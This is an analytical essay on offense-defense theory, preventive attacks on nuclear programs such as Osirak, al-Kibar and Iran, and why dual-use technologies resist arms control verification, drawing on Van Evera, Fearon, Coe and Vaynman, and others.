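In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) argues that easy conquest makes war more likely in ten ways. It tempts opportunists, and it pushes frightened states to seize more defensible borders and to resist more fiercely when a neighbor expands. States gain more by striking first, and by striking before they decline. Governments more often present each other with a fait accompli, a sudden move that leaves the other side to back down or fight. They reach fewer agreements, keep more secrets, build up arms faster, and adopt offensive plans that make conquest easier still. Van Evera thinks that a mistaken belief in easy conquest has the same effects, and that such mistakes are more common than cases where conquest really is easy.

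He argues that the incentives for preemption and prevention depend on how much a given change in forces matters. Suppose that A has twice B's forces today and will have half of B's forces in ten years. If an attacker needs three times the defender's forces to win, neither state can conquer the other now or later, so A can tolerate the change. If an attacker needs only 1.5 times the defender's forces, A could conquer B today and B could conquer A in ten years. The same change in forces then produces a bigger drop from p1 to p2 in the inequality. For the same reason, a surprise attack that destroys part of the rival's army also gains more when an attacker needs a smaller advantage to win.

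Van Evera's claim holds only up to a point. In the formula that Bressler and colleagues use for an attacker's chance of winning, lower values of the offense-defense balance favor offense. If attacker A goes from having twice its rival's forces to having half as many, its chance of winning falls by 26 percentage points at a balance of 3 and by 33 points at a balance of 1. But at 0.1 it falls by only 12 points, because either side would probably win if it attacked. At that extreme, the main danger comes from the advantage of going first. Van Evera is mostly concerned with the range where the formula supports his claim, since he uses "offense dominant" to mean that conquest is easier than usual and thinks conquest is almost never easier than defense.

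Van Evera had emphasized this argument in earlier work. Fearon (1997) replied in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* that an advantage for the attacker can also make leaders more cautious. A king can fight over a border province for years with little risk to his throne when defense is strong, but a failed attack may end with the enemy in his capital if armies can move fast and win decisively.

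Fearon illustrates this with a state that values territory by its square root, so it cares more about keeping its last province than about gaining an extra one. Suppose a war can end only in total victory or total defeat, with equal chances. The state values that gamble at 0.5, the same as safe possession of a quarter of the land. Two such states would therefore accept any division that gives each at least a quarter, rather than fight. Now suppose that defense is stronger, and the war is equally likely to end in victory, defeat or a stalemate that leaves each side with half. The gamble is now worth 0.57, so each state insists on at least 32 percent of the land. The range of shares a state can hold in a peaceful division shrinks from 25–75 percent to 32–68 percent, even though an attack is less likely to bring total victory.

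He adds that whether a bargain exists depends only on the value of attacking, since a state can choose to attack but cannot choose to be attacked. A weapon that makes war more destructive for the state on whose territory it is fought favors the offense in one sense, but it gives neither side a better reason to start a war if each side's chances and costs as an attacker stay the same.

Fearon concedes that these effects usually occur together. Better transport makes total defeat more likely, which favors caution, but it can also increase the reward for moving first. Van Evera calls the argument deductively sound but says that very few leaders in history have cited easy conquest as a reason for restraint. The argument also depends on how much the attacker risks. A government that sends its whole army across a border may lose the country, while one that bombs a much weaker state's laboratories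 usually risks some aircraft and whatever retaliation the victim can manage. Fearon's argument gives little reason to expect restraint in the second case, which is the more likely form of attack on a weapons program.

### Attacking on suspicion

In the preventive model, the odds change on their own, as they might if B's economy were growing faster. Debs and Monteiro (2014) argue in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in military power. A state can choose not to invest, so how well its rival can observe that choice is crucial.

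In the model, peace prevails if A can observe perfectly whether B starts a weapons program. B knows that A would attack before the weapon was finished, so it doesn't start. If B might go undetected, it may be tempted to arm in secret and confront A with a finished weapon. A knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that a program exists.

Even a small suspicion can be enough to make A attack, as a calculation with the earlier numbers shows (it is a simplification, not their model). Suppose A now has 0.7 of the prize. If B has no secret program, this division continues and A gets 0.7 × 6 = 4.2. If B does have one, A gets 0.7 today and at most 0.35 of the future prize, for a total of at most 2.45. Attacking is worth 4 either way. If A puts the chance of a secret program at 20 percent, waiting is worth at most 0.2 × 2.45 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 3.85, so A attacks even though, by its own estimate,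 there is an 80 percent chance that B is not arming.

Under these assumptions, A attacks whenever it puts the chance that B has a program above about 11 percent. The threshold is this low because A loses only 0.2 from war, while the whole prize is worth 6. If A lost 1 from war, it would hold back until it put the chance above about 57 percent. A state therefore needs less evidence to attack when it can strike effectively without losing much. An innocent B would want to prove that it has no program, but that is hard if a program would leave no visible trace, and B may also have ordinary military secrets to keep.

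### The promise that nobody can check

A treaty can solve the commitment problem if each side can see whether the other is keeping it. Suppose B agrees not to build its new weapon, and the present division continues. A then gets 4.2 and B gets 1.8. If A attacks instead, A can expect 4 and B 1.75. Both prefer the treaty, even though B gives up the chance to become stronger. Fearon likewise argues that rising states in general may want to limit or give away some of their new strength to avoid an attack. He sees an example in the old European diplomatic custom of expecting a state that gained territory to let its rivals make compensating gains.

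B would do better still by signing the treaty and breaking it. It would get 0.3 of the prize today and 0.65 of the future prize, for a total of 3.55. A can work this out too, so it has no reason to trust B's signature alone. Inspectors can remove B's reason to cheat if they can find a violation while A's chance of winning is still close to 0.7, because A could then respond in time. If they report the violation after A's chance has fallen to 0.3, it is too late for A to respond.

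According to Van Evera, when conquest is easy, states need verification more but find it harder to get. A small violation can have large military consequences. Governments are also more secretive, so they can negotiate only about the few matters that can still be checked with near certainty.

In these models, a military breakthrough that no treaty can limit removes most of the ways to avoid war. It may shift the odds of victory too suddenly for a series of small concessions to keep up. If preparing it looks like civilian research, as with some dual-use technologies, even a peaceful rival can't prove to inspectors that it is refraining. Both governments might want to stop and be willing to give something up for an agreement, but neither could rely on the other's promise.

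Even then, attacking makes sense only if the losses from war are low enough. If A's losses were 2 instead of 0.2 in the earlier example, an attack would be worth only 2.2. A could get up to 2.75 by waiting, even if its future chance of winning fell to 0.3, so a bargain would again be possible. If B had a second-strike force, A's losses would be far higher than 2. A would then usually do better to build the new weapon itself or find some protection against it, which may start an arms race but does not require a war.

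## Does history bear the theory out?

The formulas so far take the offense-defense balance as given. To test the theory against history, scholars have to determine what the balance was in 1750 or 1914, and they have argued for decades about how to do that.

### Can anyone measure the balance?

Jack Levy, a political scientist who compiled one of the standard data sets on great-power war, complained in 1984 that writers used "offense-defense balance" to mean several different things. Some meant how easily an army can take territory. Others meant the cost of offsetting a rival's forces, the incentive to strike first, or the character of the weapons. A claim that is true under one definition may be false under another. For example, a missile with ten accurate warheads gives each side a strong reason to fire first, but it doesn't make the other country any easier to occupy. Levy concluded that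 the concept was too vague to be useful in theoretical work.

In practice, it is also easy to confuse the offense-defense balance with military power. Fearon points out that historians often say tanks favored the attacker in the 1930s. Yet analysts in the 1970s and 1980s held that the front between NATO and the Warsaw Pact favored the defender, even without nuclear weapons, although tanks dominated the forces on both sides. Germany's advantage in the 1930s came from learning to use tanks effectively before its rivals did. If every army had used them effectively, that decade might also count as a defensive one.

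Van Evera uses the broadest definition of the balance. Besides weapons and geography, he counts military doctrine, the social order inside states, and diplomacy. He includes diplomacy because a country is harder to conquer if a strong outsider will come to its aid. Richard Betts, in a collection of essays reviewed by Strategic Studies Quarterly, called the result a "gross megavariable". Fearon objects that the definition is close to circular. Governments that are content with what they have tend to form defensive alliances and stay at peace, so saying that a defensive balance kept them peaceful explains little.

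Glaser and Kaufmann answered that military analysts already do the work needed to calculate their cost ratio. In a net assessment, planners compare two sides' forces, terrain and likely plans to estimate who would win. They can then repeat the estimate with larger and larger attacking forces until the attack succeeds, and work out what that force costs. But the result depends on the net assessment, which can be badly wrong. Before the 1991 Gulf War, many forecasts put American deaths in the thousands, but fewer than 150 Americans died in battle. *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones 2001) also reports criticism that the ratio ignores how the two sides' choices interact and still mixes the balance with power and skill.

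Stephen Biddle's research on twentieth-century battles raises a harder problem for the theory, because he found that results depended more on how armies used their forces than on which weapons they had. In March 1918, German infantry advancing in small groups from cover to cover, behind a short and intense bombardment, broke through the British lines and gained about 40 miles. Their weapons were much the same as those that had failed to break the trenches for three years. In July 1944, the British attacked near Caen with more than a thousand tanks and a huge bomber force, but German defenses arranged in depth stopped them after about seven miles.

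If Biddle is right, two pairs of states with identical weapons can have quite different balances. Glaser and Kaufmann's assumption that both sides use their forces well is reasonable for judging what a technology makes possible, but real armies may take years to learn the best methods, and they fought the wars in the historical record while they were still learning. Lynn-Jones recommends giving up the search for a single balance and accepting that there are several theories, each with its own definition. This is sensible, but it means that evidence for one version can't be used to support another.

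### Two readings of European history

Van Evera tested the theory on ancient China and on Europe and the United States since 1789. If the theory is right, war should be more common in periods when conquest is easy or when leaders think it is. The most exposed states, and those with the best chances to expand, should fight the most. In China, attack grew stronger over several centuries before unification, so war should have become more frequent. The United States is unusually safe from invasion, so it should start fewer wars than other countries. Van Evera reports that all three cases support the theory, but calls part of the American test rather weak.

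The European case is the most detailed. The table gives his scores for the great powers.

| Period | Military factors favored | All factors, including diplomacy, favored | Leaders thought all factors favored | Great-power war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1792 | Defense | Neither | Neither | Medium |
| 1792–1815 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1816–56 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
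| 1856–71 | Neither | Attack | Attack | Medium |
| 1871–90 | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |
| 1890–1918 | Defense | Defense | Attack | High |
| 1919–45 | Attack | Attack | Attack | High |
| 1945–1990s | Defense | Defense | Defense | Low |

War correlates more closely with what leaders believed about the offense-defense balance than with the actual balance, mostly because of the years 1890 to 1918. For 1856–71, diplomacy determines how the balance is rated. Britain had turned inward and Russia had lost interest in keeping the western powers in balance, so Prussia could fight Denmark, Austria and France in turn without another power intervening. When a new German attack on France seemed possible in 1875, Britain and Russia warned Germany against it.

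The fit is impressive, but it covers only eight periods, and Van Evera scored them himself, knowing when the wars had happened. He acknowledges that the scores are his own estimates.

Fearon used a measure that depends less on an author's judgment. Wars between roughly equal opponents should be long and indecisive if defense is strong, and short and ended by decisive battles if attack is strong. He used Levy's data to compare the period from 1648 to the French Revolution with the century between Napoleon and the First World War.

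| | 1648–1789 | 1815–1913 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with a great power on both sides | 20 | 4 |
| Such wars per year | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| Median length of wars involving any great power | 4 years | Under 10 months |
| Average battle deaths of the great powers in those wars | 152,000 | 38,620 |

By this measure, the earlier period favored the defense, and military historians mostly agree. Seventeenth-century engineers had built fortresses that could take most of a summer to besiege, and a general who bypassed one exposed his supply lines. Frederick the Great thought that the most a prince could hope to win was a small frontier town, or land that would not repay the cost of taking it. Napoleon's mass army ended this kind of war. Yet the great powers fought each other less than a third as often in the century after him as they had before, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

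Van Evera and Fearon disagree most sharply about the peaceful years from 1815 to the 1850s. Van Evera argues that defense had the advantage then, partly because conservative governments gave up mass armies. Fearon replies that every government still knew how to raise one, so keeping a small standing army only made a state easier to overrun. If Fearon is right, one of Van Evera's best cases no longer supports his theory.

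Fearon argues that wars became less frequent because decisive warfare makes rulers more cautious. Between 1648 and the Revolution, no great-power monarch lost the throne because of a war. A study he cites, covering 1815 to 1975, found that 18.8 percent of governments that fought a war fell violently during it or within three years. The figure was 29.5 percent for those that lost and 44 percent for those that lost a war they had started.

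His measure also has a weakness, because wars can become shorter even if the balance stays the same. Great powers that started wars won slightly more than half of them before 1800 and almost three-quarters in the nineteenth century. Leaders may have become choosier and attacked only when they expected to win easily. If so, the short wars of the period would reflect their caution as much as technology.

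Fearon accepts two pieces of evidence for the theory. The first is that, of 67 wars between states since 1815, 59 were between neighbors or countries separated by less than 150 miles of water, and distance helps the defender. Neighbors also have more to quarrel about, so distance can't be the whole explanation. The second is that the great powers have avoided major war with each other in the nuclear age, although such wars had been getting rarer since about 1500. The balance may matter a great deal when something as large as an ocean or a nuclear arsenal shifts it, while ordinary changes in weapons may be too small to stand out among the other causes of war.

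### Do particular technologies change the risk of war?

*Grasping the Technological Peace* (Lieber 2000) examines four developments rather than scoring whole periods: railroads, the artillery and small-arms revolution, tanks and nuclear weapons. The usual view is that mobility helps the attacker and firepower helps the defender, so railroads and tanks should have made war more likely, and better guns and nuclear weapons should have made it less likely. Lieber concludes that technology occasionally favors one side, but that beliefs about a technological balance have had little effect on whether states go to war.

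*War and the Engineers*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Lieber's later book on the same subject, summarizes his reasoning that attackers have found ways around firepower and that mobility can help a defender as well as an attacker. Railroads, for example, can carry an invading army to the border, but a retreating defender can tear up the track behind it and use the rest of the network to rush troops to wherever its defenses are weakest. In Lieber's account, states compete because of opportunities to gain influence, and then use whatever equipment they have.

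The reviewer, Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy, objects that Lieber separates equipment from doctrine and assumes that strong armies quickly learn to make the best use of what they buy. But Germany spent the years between the world wars experimenting with its forces and reorganizing them before its tanks won in 1940. The battles Biddle studied also count against the assumption. Lieber's cases are good evidence against the idea that a weapon is inherently offensive or defensive, but they can't rule out that a combination of weapons and methods makes war more tempting.

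Gortzak, Haftel and Sweeney (2005), in *Offense-Defense Theory*, tested statistically whether shifts in the balance helped to predict the number of wars and lesser military disputes in the whole international system over time. The results cast doubt on the claim, made by some proponents, that the balance is the "master key" to war and peace. But this kind of test assigns the whole world a single balance at any given time, so averaging could hide a shift that matters on the border between France and Germany. Karen Ruth Adams, who treated nuclear deterrence as a condition separate from defense, found more support for the theory in great-power history since 1800. The statistical evidence is mixed, and it depends heavily on how each researcher coded the balance.

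### 1914, the disputed case

The First World War has shaped this theory more than any other event. In *The Cult of the Offensive and the Origins of the First World War*, Van Evera (1984) argues that European leaders mistakenly believed offense had the advantage. Repeating rifles, machine guns, barbed wire and railroads had made defense much stronger, and the American Civil War, the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War had provided evidence of this. But between 1892 and 1913 every European power adopted an offensive doctrine. Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, declared that his army "no longer knows any other law than the offensive".

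Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied supreme commander, claimed to prove mathematically that better guns helped the attacker. If 2,000 men attack 1,000 and everyone fires once a minute, the attackers fire 1,000 more bullets per minute. If everyone fires ten times a minute, the difference rises to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch ignored the fact that the defenders are protected by a trench while the attackers cross open ground. Other officers thought that high morale would make up for the machine guns, and that attacking was itself good for morale.

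German officials also expected other countries to give way to a strong state instead of uniting against it. Gottlieb von Jagow, who ran the German foreign ministry, predicted in early 1914 that fear of the German fleet would make Britain hesitate to protect France.

Van Evera thinks these beliefs created the dangers that the theory attributes to easy conquest. Each army thought that mobilizing a few days earlier could decide the war, so governments hurried when they needed time to negotiate. Russia mobilized to get ahead of others' mobilization. Germany attacked the Belgian fortress of Liège at the start of the war, apparently to reach it before the Belgians had prepared its defense. The German general staff also feared that Russia's new army and railroad program, due to finish around 1917, would soon make Germany's war plan unworkable. That prospect would have alarmed leaders much less if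 they had known how strong their own defenses were.

Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects almost all of this. Drawing on newer historical research, he argues that German leaders wanted to dominate the continent and provoked the war knowing that it would almost certainly be long and bloody. He says they had no bold plan for quick victory, and that fear of their enemies moving first was not why they attacked. Jack Snyder, who had helped develop the "cult" argument, replied in Snyder and Lieber (2008), *Correspondence*.

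If Lieber is right, 1914 is not an example of preemption caused by a mistake about weapons, though it could still be partly a preventive war. A government that expects a terrible war may fight it now if it thinks the war will be worse in three years. German worries about Russia did not depend on expecting a short war.

Fearon also objects that belief in the offensive was at its height from about 1890, but the great powers of Europe did not go to war with each other for another 24 years, which fits his argument about caution. He adds that scholars built the theory largely from the events of 1914, so Van Evera's account can't count as an independent test of it, even if every detail is correct.

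The belief may also have come partly from wanting to fight. A government that has decided to expand has good reason to tell its parliament and soldiers that victory will be quick, and so do generals whose careers depend on bold plans. If so, speeches about the offensive are poor evidence of what caused the war.

If belief does matter more than fact, a treaty that improves the real balance may not make anyone feel safer. Before 1914, European governments underestimated their defensive weapons despite evidence from three wars. Weapons that no army has used in a major war are especially risky because there is even less evidence to correct a mistake. Van Evera finds that elites usually, but not always, overrate attack. In the late 1930s, leaders outside Germany wrongly thought that defense was dominant on land, while Hitler recognized that it was not. A campaign to persuade governments that defense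 is strong would have helped in 1914 but done harm in 1938.

### When states bomb nuclear programs

Attacks on weapons programs are a narrower test, in which the offense-defense balance matters less than the logic of preventive attack. A nuclear program is a clear example of an expected shift in power, and there are enough cases to compare.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2010) covers every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country without nuclear weapons. Both were more likely when the two states had already fought each other, when the country building the program was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The prospect of retaliation or international condemnation seemed to make little difference. In 2020, another team reran the data and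 code and got the same estimate for the effect of past violence. That rules out a computing error, but it can't show that Fuhrmann and Kreps chose the right cases or variables.

Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1941 and about 2012. Most came during a war or an existing military confrontation. The Allies repeatedly attacked a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway that supplied Germany's nuclear program. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded, and Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power plant at Bushehr several times later in the same war. The United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 and 1993, and again with Britain in 1998. When two countries are already fighting, a raid on a reactor doesn't start a war that both could have avoided. In Fuhrmann's record, only Israel's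 raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 came when no war or military confrontation was under way.

The list of attacks that nearly happened is almost as long. Egypt had plans to destroy Israel's Dimona facility in 1967. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. In the 1970s, the Soviet Union unsuccessfully asked the United States to help attack a South African plant. Israel left Algeria's nuclear facilities alone even though the two countries did not have normal relations. Fuhrmann argues that Israel held back because they had never fought a major war.

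Other research supports similar conclusions. Sobek, Foster and Robison found that, across many countries, nuclear weapons programs are associated with the outbreak of military conflict. *Unfair Fights* argues that preventive conflict is more likely when the declining state starts out much stronger than its rival, and less likely when the two are about to become equally strong. Horschig's *Turning a Blind Eye* uses data from 1942 to 2023 and finds that preventive attacks on nuclear programs have become more common.

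### Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran

France supplied the Osirak reactor to Iraq for peaceful use, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had access to it. Israel's leaders believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor in June 1981, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France never rebuilt it, so Iraq lost its most obvious way to get a bomb.

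But Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, who studied the program using Iraqi sources, argues that it had lacked firm direction before the raid, and that the raid persuaded Saddam Hussein to commit serious money and staff to building a weapon. The new program was much harder to find. Fuhrmann notes that some Iraqi facilities survived the 1991 war undamaged, partly because the United States didn't know they existed or where they were. Iraq was probably closer to a bomb in 1990 than in 1981, and the program ended only because Iraq lost the war over Kuwait and had to admit inspectors.

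Nobody knows what Iraq would have done with a working reactor, so the raid may still have delayed an Iraqi bomb. But it also left Israel facing a less visible danger than the one it had removed, and it is harder to decide whether to strike again once a rival has learned to hide its program.

In September 2007, Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar with North Korean help, before it had started operating. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and few governments complained. Syria did not rebuild, but a civil war began there in 2011, so it is impossible to tell how long the raid's effect would have lasted in a stable country. Israel had first asked the United States to carry out the attack. President George W. Bush later wrote that the bombing itself would have been easy, but that striking a sovereign country without warning or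 a public justification would have caused "severe blowback".

The raids on Iraq and Syria could work because each country's nuclear program depended on one building. In about 2012, Fuhrmann listed six sites in Iran that an attacker would probably have to destroy, including enrichment plants at Natanz and near Qom, and judged that a strike was much less likely to succeed there than it had been in Iraq or Syria.

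Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and on 22 June the United States bombed the deeply buried enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, and nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan. American estimates of the damage differed widely. A preliminary Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, which leaked within days, estimated that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back by a few months. The director of the CIA said that Iran would need years to rebuild several key facilities, and in early July the Pentagon estimated the delay at one to two years.

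The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Rebuilding an enrichment industry takes far longer than making one bomb from material that already exists. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent when the attacks began, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. After the attacks, Iran restricted inspections, and the agency could no longer confirm where the material was. Its director, Rafael Grossi, thought Iran could be enriching uranium again within months.

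The United States and Israel began a second campaign in February 2026, about eight months after the first ended. Its targets went beyond the nuclear program, so the timing does not reliably measure how fast that program was recovering. But the second campaign does show that neither government thought the first had settled the matter, as critics of the commitment models would expect.

### Why the United States let the Soviet Union and China build the bomb

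The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and had unusually strong reason to fear a rival's future power. Some officers, politicians and scholars called for a preventive war. The government never came close to starting one, partly for practical reasons. It had only about 50 atomic bombs in 1948. It did not know exactly where the main Soviet nuclear sites were, and the Soviet army could have responded to an attack by overrunning Western Europe. American intelligence also thought there was plenty of time. In July 1949 the CIA estimated that the first Soviet bomb would most probably come in mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

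In 1950 NSC-68, a major review of American strategy, considered preventive war and rejected it. It judged that an atomic attack would not force the Soviet Union to surrender, and that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs and aircraft to hit back, the case for attacking weakened further, despite Eisenhower's worries about the cost of deterrence.

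China was much weaker, and the Kennedy administration seriously studied attacking its nuclear program. According to Fuhrmann, the options included using tactical nuclear weapons and sending saboteurs from Taiwan. In 1963 an American envoy sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the program, but Khrushchev was not interested. A State Department study the next year concluded that a few Chinese bombs would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would delay the program by only a few years. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one a month later.

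Fuhrmann and Kreps's predictors don't explain this decision. China was highly autocratic, its interests were far from America's, and the two had fought a bloody war in Korea a decade earlier, so all three predictors made it a prime target. The data set includes serious plans as well as attacks, so the predictors may mainly explain why a government asks for plans. Whether it then attacks seems to depend more on how much damage a raid can do and how the target can retaliate. That would also explain why retaliation can matter little in the statistics but a lot in individual decisions. Fuhrmann says that the United States held back from bombing China, and later North Korea, partly because of the military consequences. In the North Korean crisis of 1994, those included the damage that artillery within range of Seoul could do.

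The attacks fit this reading. Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 each had one vital building and no good way to hit back. Israel and the United States had talked about bombing Iran for two decades, while Iran could threaten them with its missiles, its allies in Lebanon and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. In 2024 Israel badly weakened Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally, and destroyed much of Iran's air defense. Israel and the United States attacked the next year. Iran's missiles then killed about 30 people in Israel, far fewer than many had feared. Both governments had worried about the program for years, but the harm they could expect from attacking it had only recently fallen.

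With so few cases, this is at most a plausible account, and moral and legal objections also mattered in some of them. Indian officials feared condemnation if they bombed Kahuta, and Bush gave a similar reason for not bombing Syria. The clearest pattern is that countries rarely attack the nuclear facilities of a country that already has nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's record contains only one such attack, in 1991, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona while American aircraft were already bombing Baghdad. The missiles landed nowhere near the site. The Soviet Union considered striking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but decided against it.

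## Why do dual-use technologies resist arms control?

A government that fears a rival's weapons program can propose a treaty instead of attacking. Both sides should prefer a treaty to an arms race, since they could agree to the outcome the race would produce and save the money. Yet governments spent about 2.2 percent of world output on their armed forces in 2016, and most of that spending was not limited by any agreement.

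A state can prove that it isn't arming by letting inspectors look wherever they like. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things that would help their side in a war, such as which ammunition depots are empty. Coe and Vaynman therefore find it incomplete to say, as the usual explanation does, that each side expects the other to cheat. A treaty needs enough inspection to catch cheating, but not so much that it encourages the other side to attack. If no level of inspection meets both conditions, no treaty will last.

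### Enough inspection, but not too much

Suppose that state A wants its rival, B, not to build a new weapon. B gains 4 by cheating if A fails to notice in time, and loses 1 if A notices and responds. If q is A's chance of noticing, cheating doesn't pay when

4(1 − q) ≤ q

which means that q must be at least 0.8. A's spies and satellites would catch 30 percent of violations by themselves, and each site that B opens to inspectors adds 2.5 percentage points. B therefore has to open at least 20 sites.

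B can also safely open only a limited number of sites. Suppose A would now lose 2 by breaking the treaty and attacking, but each site its inspectors see adds 0.08 to the value of an attack. If they see more than 25 sites, A would do better to attack. A treaty is possible if B opens between 20 and 25 sites. If each site added 0.25 instead, B could safely open only eight, and no treaty would satisfy both states.

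The numbers are invented, but the two thresholds come from Coe and Vaynman. If A could catch 80 percent of violations by spying, it would need no inspectors. The Washington and London naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 had no inspectors. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty expected to hear of any new one before long.

The more a weapon would change the balance of power, the more inspection a ban on it needs. If B's gain from cheating rises from 4 to 9, A has to catch 90 percent of violations, which requires inspecting 24 sites. A treaty that allows a state a hundred nuclear weapons needs less inspection than one that allows none, because a few hidden bombs would change the balance less.

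Coe and Vaynman's most surprising result is that if inspections revealed no military secrets, a treaty would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. With full access, A would immediately see B start to arm and could respond as well as it could without a treaty.

Iraq's behavior between the wars of 1991 and 2003 shows how damaging the problem can be. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors. Nearly all the obstruction took place at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of the Special Security Office, which both hid the weapons programs and guarded Saddam. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. Coe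 and Vaynman conclude that Iraq would have accepted full inspections if they had not endangered Saddam, and that this would have prevented the 2003 war. That goes too far, because the United States was already trying to remove Saddam and might not have settled for disarming him.

Neutral inspectors who report only whether a state is complying could in principle solve the problem. But the inspectors in Iraq worked for the United Nations, and Saddam had good reason to doubt that they were neutral.

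Another assumption in the model is that A will respond when it catches B. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank skeptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. If B expects to lose only 0.25 when caught, A has to detect 94 percent of violations. To do that, A would need to inspect 26 sites, one more than B can safely open, so weak enforcement can also make a treaty impossible.

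### The dead zone

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, use this reasoning to predict which technologies states can limit. Almost every military technology has some civilian use, so being dual-use can't explain why a treaty fails. They look at two features that vary across technologies. The first is civil-military distinguishability, or how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. (Jervis's variable was whether outsiders can tell attacking forces from defending ones.) The second is integration, or how deeply the technology is embedded in the wider economy and armed forces.

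In the example, distinguishability determines how much A learns about cheating from each site, and integration determines how much else A learns. If the military version is easy to recognize, each site might add 10 percentage points instead of 2.5, so B has to open only five sites. The table shows the four combinations, with the example's numbers and the technologies that Vaynman and Volpe place in each.

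| | Military use easy to recognize | Military use hard to recognize |
|---|---|---|
| **Low integration** | **Few obstacles.** 5 sites needed, 25 safe. Long-range rockets since 1970; space technology, 1957–70 | **Cheating is hard to detect.** 20 needed, 25 safe. Nuclear and chemical technology; biotechnology before 1953; long-range rockets before 1970; hypersonic vehicles; early firearms |
| **High integration** | **Inspection reveals too much.** 5 needed, 8 safe. Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery and most other conventional weapons | **Dead zone.** 20 needed, 8 safe. Cyber weapons; drones since 2006; motor vehicles; biotechnology since 1953; space technology since 1970 |

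In the dead zone, a treaty needs extensive inspection, but even a little inspection is dangerous. Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI to fall into this zone too.

One way to score how distinguishable a technology's military and civilian versions are is to ask whether they look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A warship has heavy guns and armor that a freighter lacks, and disguising it as a merchant ship would make it worse at fighting. A vaccine laboratory, however, may need no visible change to work on a weapon.

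The concept comes from Volpe's earlier work on 3D printing and nuclear programs, which also considered its implications for peaceful states. A country that wants only electricity can build reactors without alarming its neighbors if they can tell a power program from a bomb program, but otherwise it comes under suspicion along with countries that want a bomb.

How closely a technology is integrated with civilian industry and the military depends on how many uses it has and how cheap it is. Suppose two states ban armed drones but allow civilian ones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian factories to check that none was secretly making armed drones. These visits could also reveal how many military drones of other types the country could build in wartime, which buildings to bomb to prevent that, and how its companies design their power systems. Inspections of nuclear plants reveal less because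 the plants usually stand apart from other industries and military bases.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to deliver weapons. Some changed category over time, so the test covers 29 episodes. For each episode, they scored both features as high or low, looked for attempts to limit the technology, and examined what kind of inspection states had considered. They left out components and supporting technologies, such as semiconductors and electricity. Most of those would fall in the dead zone and have no treaties, but states had little reason to limit them anyway, so including them would have made the theory look better than it is.

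They judge that 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. By a count of their results, much of this support comes from distinguishability. All 18 episodes in which the military use was easy to recognize produced some kind of agreement, although three involved only terms that victors imposed on defeated countries. Only four of the 11 episodes in which it was hard to recognize produced one, including three of the six with low integration and one of the five with high integration. That difference is weak evidence that integration decides whether states reach an agreement.

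The effect of integration is clearer in the inspections that states accept. When states limited widely used conventional weapons, they either relied on their own intelligence or restricted where and when inspectors could go. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realized they couldn't accept their own proposal, because it would expose stealth technology and radar to Soviet spies. Coe and Vaynman recount that the United States later proposed access to a single production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987.

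### Rockets and satellites

Long-range rockets were once difficult to limit but later became easier to limit. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles. A 1962 American intelligence estimate had reported that the main Soviet space facilities were already known, but that the space and missile programs shared boosters and launch sites. The United States therefore wanted to inspect both programs, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

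By the early 1970s, space rockets and missiles looked different. Space rockets had grown larger, still burned liquid fuel, and took off from well-known launch centers, while missiles sat in hardened underground silos. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and in 1972 it agreed with the Soviet Union to limit their missiles.

Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without its help. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets themselves had changed. The 1962 estimate supports the second explanation, because a sharper photograph of a shared launch pad would not have shown what the next rocket was for. But silos were also fixed sites that analysts could count in satellite photographs, so the two changes probably reinforced each other.

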